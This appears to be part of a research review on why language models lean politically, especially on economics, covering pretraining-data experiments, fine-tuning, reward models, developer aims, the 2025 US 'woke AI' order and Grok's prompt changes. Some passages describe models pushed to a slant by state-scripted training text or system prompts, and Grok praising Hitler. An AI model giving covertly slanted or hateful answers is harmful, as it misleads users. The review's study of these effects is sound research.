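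Predicting a text is different from agreeing with it. Communist speeches could be easy for a model to predict because they repeat stock phrases, and nationalist ones hard because they mention unfamiliar people or use unusual words. Perplexity is better evidence of what a model was trained on than of what it will recommend. The texts were also all formal political documents, whereas Marxist writing on the web includes academic essays and forum posts.

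Fine-tuning barely changed how the parties ranked, which Lerner and Yvon take as a sign that the differences come from pretraining. That conclusion is reasonable for prediction, but fine-tuning could still have a large effect on the opinions a chatbot gives.

### Changing the text

Experiments that change only the training text can show causation, which correlations cannot. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. They then placed the resulting models on the Political Compass, where both scales run from −10 to 10.

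The models generally moved in the direction of their new text, but most of the shifts were small. The largest was on social questions, where left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side. Economic views were harder to change, and RoBERTa's stayed near the centre even after training on more partisan text and for longer. News moved its economic score more than Reddit did, by an average of 0.90 points compared with 0.61, while Reddit had the larger effect on social questions. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because news covers the economy more, while political arguments on social media are more often about culture.

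Right-wing text isn't necessarily pro-market. RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on right-wing Reddit posts from after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 than after training on earlier right-wing posts. The researchers suggest that the later posts contained more anger at the economic establishment. Balancing a corpus between left-wing and right-wing sources might therefore do little to balance the economic views in it.

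RoBERTa and GPT-2 are primitive by current standards, and RoBERTa could only fill in a missing word such as "agree" or "disagree". Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran a stronger experiment on a different political subject. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general web text. They then gave every version the same kind of standard English fine-tuning.

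After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, while the answer after training on scripted news was no and described China as a "people's democracy". The effect of the text therefore persisted after later fine-tuning, at least when that fine-tuning was in English and did not target the subject.

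Waight and colleagues also show how a small part of a corpus can matter. Text that matched state-coordinated media made up only 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large open web corpus, but between about 3% and 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. The same could be true of economics. Only about 1.3% of the sampled documents in the Pile took a side on free-market policy, but those are the documents most likely to influence an answer about it.

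The researchers say their experiment imperfectly approximates changing the original training data. Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese, so a few thousand documents may have had an unusually large effect. English text about capitalism is far more plentiful, so the same number of extra articles might hardly change a model.

A more recent experiment used English text and clearly changed political behaviour. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) first found that chatbots were more likely to accept arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it would burden workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. Across many such debates, the models were 13.6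 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument.

The team then trained copies of two Qwen3 models on articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, with both sets covering the same 52,304 subjects. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, and other researchers have found its political content to be further right than Wikipedia's. The smaller model still favoured left-wing users by 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia, but favoured right-wing users by 1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. In the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and almost zero with Grokipedia.

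Because the rest of the procedure was identical, the choice of encyclopedia must have caused the difference. Elbouanani and colleagues give good evidence that ordinary-looking reference text can change how a modern model treats political arguments. However, they did not measure economic views separately, and their debates used all the Political Compass statements, including many about social questions. The experiment also shows that new text can remove a political lean, but it does not prove that old text created it, because training on a large amount of Grokipedia text might also have removed a lean produced by fine-tuning.

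A direct test for economics would be to train two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in how they treat markets, and then fine-tune both in the same way. Waight and colleagues considered training many models from scratch on different mixtures of text for their own subject, but concluded that it would be too expensive.

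## What does fine-tuning change in a model's economic views?

Fine-tuning usually moves a model's questionnaire answers to the left, and the few results on economic questions alone mostly show the same shift. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning creates this lean, because base models answer questionnaires so erratically that their starting point is uncertain. When a model can write freely, fine-tuning can also replace one-sided political text with balanced text.

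### Why base models score near the centre

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 24 tuned models 11 political questionnaires, ten times each. On the Political Compass (−10 to 10), the tuned models averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre on the same tests.

This doesn't establish that fine-tuning created the lean, because Rozado found the base-model results inconclusive. The base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by choosing answers at random. About 42% of their responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the tuned models, even though Rozado added phrases such as "I select the answer:" to prompt a choice. Another language model then matched each response to one of the allowed answers. When Rozado checked samples by hand, he agreed with that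 model on 93% of the tuned models' responses but only 56% of the base models'.

A model can score near the political centre even if its answers have nothing to do with the questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which the base version of an earlier Olmo model answered "no" all 1,222 times. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements, answering "no" every time gives a score exactly in the middle.

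In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) measured how much models' answers change when the content of a question stays the same. They gave more than thirty models questions from the European Values Study, an international opinion survey. Each question had 5,760 versions, which covered every order of the five possible answers, eight languages, letters or numbers as labels, and three prompt endings. They scored each model by how often it gave its own most common answer. Random guessing would score about 20%. Only seven models, all tuned, averaged above 40% on the ten questions that every model received. The most consistent, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% on the full set of 24 questions. A base model's result on a single version of a questionnaire may therefore depend largely on which version it received.

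Some base models answer policy questions consistently. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and reversed the order of "support" and "oppose". The base version of Mistral Nemo always chose whichever came first, so the researchers left it out. For the base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5, the most common answer was the same in both orders more than 85% of the time. These three scored near the political centre, except for Llama on the 2022 questions, where it fell between weak and strong Democrats. Their fine-tuned versions all scored close to strong Democrats.

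This is better evidence that fine-tuning moves models to the left, because a preference for the first answer cannot explain it. But it does not rule out every kind of noise, since a model that supported nearly every proposal would also give the same answers in both orders and could still end up near the centre.

Researchers can measure a base model's political slant from the text it writes instead of using questionnaires. Rozado's later study did this and found a mild left lean in base models. One of its methods compared the models' policy recommendations with the vocabulary of the US Congress, where Democrats more often say "minimum wage" and Republicans more often say "job creators". Averaged over all the methods, every base model in the study was less slanted than the least slanted tuned model.

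*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found a similar pattern in answers about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On neutral questions, three base models were 0.127 points more positive about Biden than about Trump on a sentiment score, and their tuned versions were 0.184 points more positive. On questions about the drawbacks of each man's policies, the gap was 0.012 in the base models and 0.117 in the tuned ones. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) examined news articles written by models and found a significant political shift only in the tuned models.

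These writing tests suggest that models have a weak lean before fine-tuning and a stronger one afterwards. None gives separate results for economic views. Rozado also points out that base models often write incoherently, which could hide part of any lean they have.

### Twelve scales and a set of guesses

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) offers two kinds of evidence about fine-tuning, one much weaker than the other. The weaker evidence comes from asking seven commercial chatbots to estimate how they would have answered a set of political scales without fine-tuning. Their actual answers were on average 13% more liberal than their estimates of a typical American's answers. They estimated that without fine-tuning the difference would have been only 3%. ChatGPT estimated the largest change, from 34% more liberal to 6% more conservative.

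Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no internal record of what each stage of training did to it. Chatbots have learned from a lot of writing about chatbots, including the common claim that human feedback makes them more liberal, so their guesses about how training changed them may repeat that claim.

In the stronger part, the researchers measured the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on twelve scales. The table shows the two economic scales and four others. Higher scores mean more liberal views on government services and sexism, and more conservative views on the rest.

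| Scale | Possible scores | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic system justification | 17 to 153 | 100 | 70 | 22% to the left |
| Government services | 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5 | 7% to the left |
| Pew ideology scale | −10 to 10 | −10 | −10 | None |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 8 to 72 | 68 | 40 | 43% to the left |
| Sexism | 5 to 25 | 5 | 24 | 95% to the left |
| Party identification | 1 to 7 | 3 | 4 | 14% to the right |

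Across all twelve scales, the tuned model was 11% more liberal. Neuman and colleagues note that this matches the average of the chatbots' guesses, but the match is probably a coincidence. Meta's own chatbot, the one most closely related to the model they measured, gave the opposite answer, that it would be slightly more liberal without fine-tuning. The 11% also depends heavily on the sexism scale, without which the average change is about 3%.

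The base model's scores are hard to interpret as political opinions. It strongly agreed with every sexist statement, yet chose the liberal option in all ten pairs on the Pew scale, which covers subjects such as regulation, care for the poor and immigration. Few people hold that combination of views. A tendency to agree, or to choose the answer in a certain position, would explain the scores more easily.

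The economic system justification scale matters most here because it measures how strongly someone defends existing economic arrangements. The base model scored above the midpoint of 85 and the tuned model scored 70, so if both scores are accurate, fine-tuning turned mild support for the economic system into mild criticism. But the base model's other answers look like noise, so its score on this scale may not be reliable. The tuned model's score is also far above 17, the score of someone who condemns the system on every item.

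### Economic questions alone

Most other comparisons give less detail on economics, and the size of the lean often varies between tests. In Rozado's 2024 study, the tuned models averaged 33 on the economic scale of one short quiz, clearly to the left of the neutral score of 50, but they did not differ significantly from neutral on the economic scale of the Nolan Test. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that fine-tuning moved models to the left from base scores around zero. However, most tuned models showed different levels of bias on the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, and their economic bias sometimes differed between the two. A change of several points on one questionnaire may be much smaller on another.

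Results from the seven consistent models in the European survey experiment suggest that fine-tuning produces firmer answers on some subjects than on others. Labat and colleagues grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, and used entropy to measure how much a model's answers varied. An entropy of 0 means the model always gave the same answer, and the maximum, about 1.58, means it gave all three equally often.

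The models consistently rejected the idea that employers should prefer men to women, in every language and with an average entropy of only 0.32. They supported taxes to prevent pollution almost as consistently (0.46). Their answers varied more on whether receiving social benefits is shameful (1.30), whether people without work turn lazy (1.16) and whether work should come before leisure (1.34). Some of this variation was systematic, since models answered differently in different languages, especially on the value of work. Much of the rest depended on the order of the answer options.

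Labat and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models harmless may explain the difference. This training covers discrimination and environmental damage more than work and benefits. This fits the evidence on fine-tuning data in the previous section, where the example conversations were clearly more one-sided than web text on civil rights but not on markets. The pollution tax is also an economic policy, but the models may have been responding more to the pollution than to the tax.

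Fine-tuning also doesn't seem to make models better at predicting socialist writing. On Lerner and Yvon's scale from 0 to 4 for how well models predict party programmes, scores for socialist and other left parties never rose by more than 0.1 points after fine-tuning, and they fell by 0.4 points in two of the five pairs of models.

### A clearer result about countries

The clearest case of fine-tuning producing a preference concerns countries, not economics. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (May 2026), Bladon and Bent compared the base and tuned versions of seven models of similar size. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They also swapped the order of the countries and reversed their roles. The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which a country that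 the models picked often for one question was usually one they rarely picked for the opposite question.

The researchers measured favouritism in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model chose a given country, so zero means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, not significantly different from zero. The tuned version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The base model put more than 99% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so it was at least responding in the right format.

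In six of the seven families, fine-tuning moved the model in the direction expected from the developer's home country. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, the exception being 01.AI's Yi. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. A simple count of six out of seven is not enough to rule out chance.

The results for two of the families need particular caution. Mistral's base model almost never put its probability on the permitted answers. The base version of GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, behaved as though it might already have had some instruction training. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have preferences that their questions failed to detect, so their title is stronger than their evidence, although the change in Qwen is hard to dismiss.

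For economics, the result mainly shows that a strong preference can appear during fine-tuning, even if the base model was trained on a great deal of text from the country concerned. But a Chinese company may train its models specifically on questions about China. Ordinary training to be a helpful assistant might have no such effect on views about taxes or markets.

### When partisan text becomes balanced

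Questionnaires don't show what fine-tuning does inside a model. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined this by comparing internal activity in the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the same two models that Neuman and colleagues measured. Meta fine-tuned the model with example answers and preference tuning, without reinforcement learning.

Llama 3.1 8B processes text by passing lists of 4,096 numbers through 32 layers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the tuned model and trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote each tweet. At layer 18, the probe gave a Republican tweet a higher score than a Democratic one in about 94% of random pairs.

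The probe works by giving each of the 4,096 numbers a weight. For any new piece of text, the partisan score is

s = h · ω

where h is the list of numbers at layer 18 and ω is the list of weights. The calculation multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A positive score means that the model's internal state resembles its state on Republican tweets, and a negative score means that it resembles its state on Democratic ones.

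Tam then gave both versions of the model the beginnings of 84 sentences. Some were political, some were historical or scientific, and some had nothing to do with politics, such as one about cooking a steak. The standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread) was 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the tuned model.

Fine-tuning also changed the text the model wrote. The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but described access to abortion as "a right, not a privilege". When the sentence began with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model continued as if the think tank were writing. The tuned model described Medicare for All neutrally, listed arguments for and against abortion access, and introduced the Heritage Foundation as a conservative organisation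 before listing its positions. The two versions gave similar advice about the steak.

This fits a base model with no single persona, since American writers disagree about Medicare for All. The tuned model writes as an assistant explaining the dispute.

Tam also found that the model still contained the partisan material. A second tool, a sparse autoencoder, separated the model's internal activity into thousands of features. Five of these responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Biden or progressive campaigning. On the 84 sentences, some of the five were occasionally active in the base model, but none were active in the tuned model.

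To test whether such features affect the text, Tam strengthened some of them while the models were writing. When Tam strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base model called diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model went on describing their aims. In earlier work, however, Tam had pushed the tuned model along the whole partisan direction, and it produced partisan text. Fine-tuning had made the model's political knowledge harder to trigger but had not removed it.

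Tam built the probe on the tuned model, so it may not fit the base model, and Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as Democratic or Republican. The narrower spread could come partly from a more uniform style. A feature that responds to formal, numbered writing contributed most to the tuned model's score on 83 of the 84 sentences.

The Heritage Foundation sentence also had an unusually large effect on the base model's spread, because it scored 1.253 compared with an average of 0.101. Without it, the standard deviation would fall from 0.235 to about 0.20, still almost three times the tuned model's. The more serious limits are that Tam studied one small model and that few of the published examples concern economics.

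The tuned model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side of the scale. Tam does not interpret this as a conservative lean, because about two-thirds of the score is a constant that reflects the congressional tweets and is the same for every sentence, whatever its politics.

### Created, strengthened or covered with balance?

These results may mean that fine-tuning creates the lean. The steady base models were near the centre of the American survey, which supports this reading, and the change in Qwen shows that fine-tuning can create a lean on another subject. Rozado suggests that the instructions given to human raters, or the cultural norms they share, could produce the lean by accident. Many developers may also have trained their models on text from ChatGPT, which already leaned left, though Rozado doubts that this could explain every model.

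Another possibility is that fine-tuning strengthens a weak lean from pretraining, perhaps simply by making the model more decisive. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, the base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a variation of only 9 percentage points. The tuned version's average was 50%, but its variation was 41 points, so it answered many questions with a firm yes or no.

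Fine-tuning can make a model look strongly left-wing by strengthening slight preferences it learned in pretraining. Suppose a base model gives the left-wing answer a probability of 55% on each of 100 economic questions. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it will choose about 55 left-wing answers and 45 right-wing ones, and will score near the centre on a questionnaire. If fine-tuning raises each probability to 95%, the same model will score far to the left. In 2024, Rozado similarly raised the possibility that a lean from the training text might become visible only after politically neutral fine-tuning.

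Greater decisiveness cannot explain why Qwen's slight preference against China became a strong one in its favour. It also cannot explain why Llama moved from mildly defending the economic system to mildly criticising it, if the base model's score is real. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring the probabilities that a base model gives to economic statements and their opposites, then checking whether tuning strengthens the base model's leaning or reverses it. Including the opposite statements would also cancel out any general tendency to say yes or no.

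Fine-tuning seems more likely to strengthen a model's economic views than to create them, although the evidence is not strong. Base models' writing already leans slightly left, and the pretraining text opposes free-market policy about as strongly as the fine-tuning data do. Comparing only the first and last versions of a model cannot show whether example conversations, preference tuning or a reward model caused the change.

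Tam's results support a third reading, in which fine-tuning makes models give balanced answers that hide their partisan differences. Tam argues that the left lean in other studies may come from their forced-choice format. This helps explain why the lean shrinks when models can answer more freely, but not why forced answers fall mostly on the left rather than evenly on both sides. People also saw a left slant in many models' free-form answers, so the balance is incomplete in at least some of them. Tam's published examples are mostly the openings of answers, which could be neutral even if the rest recommended one side.

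The strengthening and covering explanations can both be true of the same model. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was more critical than the base version when it had to rate statements about the economic system. But in open-ended continuations of a sentence about Medicare for All, the base version attacked the policy, while the tuned version described it.

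## Do developers' goals push models to the left?

Developers can give a model a political lean deliberately, or accidentally while training it to be considerate and accurate. xAI has openly tried to move Grok's answers to the right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all say they want balanced models, so if their models lean left, the lean is more likely to be accidental. Training models to behave well in general probably does push them to the left on some subjects, but the evidence on economics is mixed.

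### Is a left lean inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the left lean appears during this training, not before it.
2. These goals contain moral judgements. In practice, a harmless model avoids hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and an honest one follows the best evidence or expert consensus.
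3. These judgements correlate with left-wing principles. Liberals care most about harm and fairness. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out. Denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right.
4. A model that meets the goals will therefore lean left, and developers could remove the lean only by making the model less honest or less harmless.

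Hagendorff's claim about when the lean appears is too strong. It is based partly on Rozado's 2024 study, but Rozado found the base-model results inconclusive. The open pretraining corpora also already lean against free-market policy.

The claim that the goals contain moral judgements is harder to deny. But the argument barely considers helpfulness, one of the three goals. A helpful model would write equally good speeches for a socialist and a free-marketeer, so this goal should make models more balanced.

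The argument is weakest where it treats a correlation as a necessity. People who worry most about harm may tend to vote left, but someone can worry about harm and still favour free markets. Hagendorff also cites research linking left-wing governments to lower inequality, less military spending and better public health. The list leaves out growth, employment and prices, where supporters of markets would expect the right to do better.

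### Harm and fairness in economics

Concern about harm can support either side of most economic disputes. Someone who worries about low-paid workers might support a higher minimum wage because it raises their pay, or oppose it because some of them could lose their jobs. Someone who wants less poverty might favour larger benefits or faster growth. Secure property rights protect small farmers from having their land seized. Fairness can mean equal shares or letting people keep what they earn. Deferring to experts sometimes means favouring markets, since most economists are sceptical of rent control and broad tariffs.

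A model could still associate concern for harm with left-wing economics if the people who wrote its training text usually did. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 tuned models, including GPT-5.2. They gave each model answers to a moral questionnaire that either endorsed or rejected a moral value, told it that the answers described its own outlook, and then gave it the Political Compass. The table shows how far apart the endorsing and rejecting versions were on the economic scale (−10 to 10).

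| Moral value | Average effect of endorsing it instead of rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 6.52 points to the left |
| Care | 5.76 points to the left |
| Deontology (following moral duties) | 1.49 points to the left |
| Purity | 0.61 points to the right |
| Loyalty | 1.81 points to the right |
| Utilitarianism (seeking the greatest overall benefit) | 2.35 points to the right |
| Authority | 2.90 points to the right |

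The results for care and fairness support Hagendorff, but the result for utilitarianism does not. Utilitarians also take harm seriously, yet endorsing their view moved 11 of the 12 models to the right and did not move the other. However, only one model crossed the centre of the scale, so utilitarianism mostly made left-leaning models less left-leaning.

The large effects of care and fairness should be interpreted with caution. A model told to reject care is playing a callous person, and part of the 5.76-point effect of care may come from that role. The models may also have been describing the politics of people who hold these values, without working out which policies the values support. When Yuan and colleagues asked them to predict the answers of another person with the same moral outlook, the effects were almost the same size (5.86 points for care and 6.43 for fairness). This fits Marks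 and colleagues' account, in which training a model to sound considerate can also give it the politics of considerate-sounding writers.

Developers with similar goals still produce different models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI differed in how they traded off values such as care and fairness against values such as loyalty and authority.

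### Reward models trained on facts

Honesty is easier to isolate than harmlessness, because researchers can train a model on plain facts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers, in this way. Their models are small and old by current standards, but Hagendorff relies on the result.

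The team first had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. Three existing reward models, all trained on human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models leaned further left, though their training data also differed.

Human preferences include opinions, so Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each of four datasets: questions designed to draw out false answers, claims about people and things from Wikipedia, school-style science questions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements still received a higher average score than right-leaning ones.

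The team also compared topics. For each economic topic, the table combines the published overall effect with the effect for that topic. A negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so effect sizes can't be compared between them.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Health care | −0.54 | +0.02 |
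| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Income inequality | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |

The models trained on human preferences favoured the left on every economic topic here except taxation. The models trained on facts showed a large gap only on labour unions, and their gaps on health care and the minimum wage were close to zero. Training on facts therefore made these models lean left overall, but did not give them a general preference for state intervention.

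Hagendorff argues that accurate models lean left, because accepting the scientific consensus on climate or public health puts a model closer to liberals. This may be true of some chatbots, but it explains little in this experiment. Political examples made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the team removed them before training. The remaining facts about science and everyday life seem unlikely to show that unions are good for workers.

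The datasets might instead contain accidental clues. If false statements used the word "not" more often, and right-leaning statements did too, a model could learn to give both lower scores. To check, the team trained a simple model that could use only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models but not on the other three datasets. The political statements could also contribute to the lean, since GPT-3.5 may have made the left-leaning ones sound more agreeable.

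A third explanation is that the models learned in pretraining to associate accurate-sounding text with left-leaning opinions. If the two often appear together, a model trained to reward one may also reward the other. Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* raises this possibility, and reports that Fulay was most surprised to find the same bias whichever dataset the team used. Pretraining would explain that consistency, because all 12 reward models started from Pythia, whose pretraining text opposes free-market policy.

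Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model's values can come from its base model, though they did not repeat the political test. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. In an earlier example, the researchers asked two reward models that a developer had trained on the same data for the greatest thing ever in one word. The Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version "Love". The probabilities that the pretrained models gave to such words differed in the same way.

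A preference for the word "freedom" is not clear evidence of a view on free markets, but the method would suit the political question well. Researchers could train reward models on the same facts, starting from base models pretrained on text with different political leanings. If pretraining is responsible, the reward models' political lean should change with the base model.

### What developers say they want

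According to OpenAI, ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and should be objective by default, though users can ask for something else. The company's test penalises a model for expressing personal opinions, covering an issue one-sidedly, dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant or refusing a political question without good reason. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the company has held feedback sessions with groups from across the political spectrum.

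OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT slants a political answer. The economy and work also make up only 12.9% of the bias test, according to AI News' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5*.

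Anthropic has trained models on written character traits since early 2024, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to explain different perspectives on controversial subjects without taking sides, with abortion, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice given as examples. None of these examples is mainly economic. The list is only illustrative, but such training might teach a model to be more careful about abortion than about taxes.

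To test the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides on 150 topics. A model scores well if it gives both sides equally thorough and well-supported help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. More recently, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model can score well and still lean left on questionnaires.

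Both companies used their own models as graders. Andrew Hall objects to this in *AI's Political Architecture*, partly because a model may fail to detect a bias that it shares. Hall's research also found that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers too, and its grades matched Claude's 92% of the time. That makes favouritism towards Claude less likely, but both graders could still miss the same biases.

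Meta has acknowledged the problem most directly, writing in a statement quoted by Hagendorff that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides. Llama 4's score of 66% suggests that Meta had not succeeded, but it doesn't show which side received the better help. The score also depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted neutral, helpful-sounding replies that did not do what the user had asked.

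xAI has a different aim. A spokesperson told Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and gave "unfiltered, evidence-based answers". Musk praised it for answering "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, a question on which Gemini called the answer complex. OpenAI would probably count a flat answer to such a question as a fault. The examples that Musk shared were about culture and Donald Trump, so they give no indication of what xAI wants Grok to say about markets.

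Developers could also reward balance directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method in which a judge model rates the political slant of an answer from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. A balanced answer gets four points, a 2 or 4 gets two, and a 1 or 5 gets one. Other training examples reward helpfulness. Tam's comparison of two versions of Llama suggests that fine-tuning can produce such balance. Hagendorff could object that balance is dishonest when one side has the facts wrong, but this objection is weaker on questions such as how high taxes should be, where people disagree about values as well as facts.

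### The US government's neutrality rule

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). At the signing, he urged American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself names only one ideology as a target, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and does not mention Marxism or economic policy.

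The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful when users want facts, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. Because this last rule covers only intentional choices, a political lean that arose by accident could break only the broader neutrality requirement, and the order does not explain how to measure neutrality.

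Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. They must ask each vendor for a way for users to report biased answers, and for documents such as its acceptable use policy and a summary of how the developer built the model. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its own contracts.

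Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance mainly requires disclosure and doesn't ban any particular model. A critique in Lawfare objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that the rules largely don't apply to existing contracts. A company could therefore meet the requirements without changing any of its model's answers about the economy.

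### Did the models change?

Grok's answers on economics moved to the right after xAI changed its instructions. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, repeating them with system prompts xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes instructions to be "politically incorrect" and to distrust the mainstream media. Fortune (2025) had also reported a new instruction to assume that some media information is biased.

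By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) adds that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Grok praised Hitler in early July, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's next update moved its answers sharply to the left, before the company reversed the shift within days.

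The Decoder also reports that a business version of Grok, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's or Gemini's. xAI had therefore chosen the lean and produced it with a few sentences of instructions instead of new training. Economic answers were easier to move to the right than social ones, whereas in Feng's earlier experiments with extra training text, economic views were harder to change.

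Only a few weeks later, Americans rated Grok as the most left-leaning major model. Both results could be right if the raters saw answers that Grok had produced without xAI's political prompts.

It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic have achieved the balance they want. OpenAI's models improved on the company's own test, but the Washington Post and Chalmers studies reached different conclusions about how balanced those models are. Neither study compared models before and after a company's neutrality training, so neither can show how much that training achieved.

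### Do models share their makers' politics?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for political differences without asking models for their opinions. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official UN languages. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how positively the writer seemed to view the person. The researchers had labelled the figures with political themes, such as equality or nationalisation, so they could compare the average rating for each theme.

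Western models gave relatively high ratings to figures associated with equality, human rights and minority groups. They were relatively critical of figures associated with nationalisation, protectionism and Marxism, while Russian models were more favourable to all three. We would expect Western models to be more favourable to Marxist figures if their developers had passed on a sympathy for Marxism. But the ratings don't isolate economic views, because a model may rate a Soviet leader badly for repression rather than central planning.

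Ratings also varied with the language of the question, and models were relatively favourable to advocates of free markets when asked in Arabic. A developer's politics cannot explain why the same model gives different ratings in different languages.

Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures with progressive social values, and Grok to those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. That matches the popular image of Google and xAI. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini, which few people would have predicted from those companies' reputations. The test used Grok 1.5, which came out well before the prompt changes of 2025.

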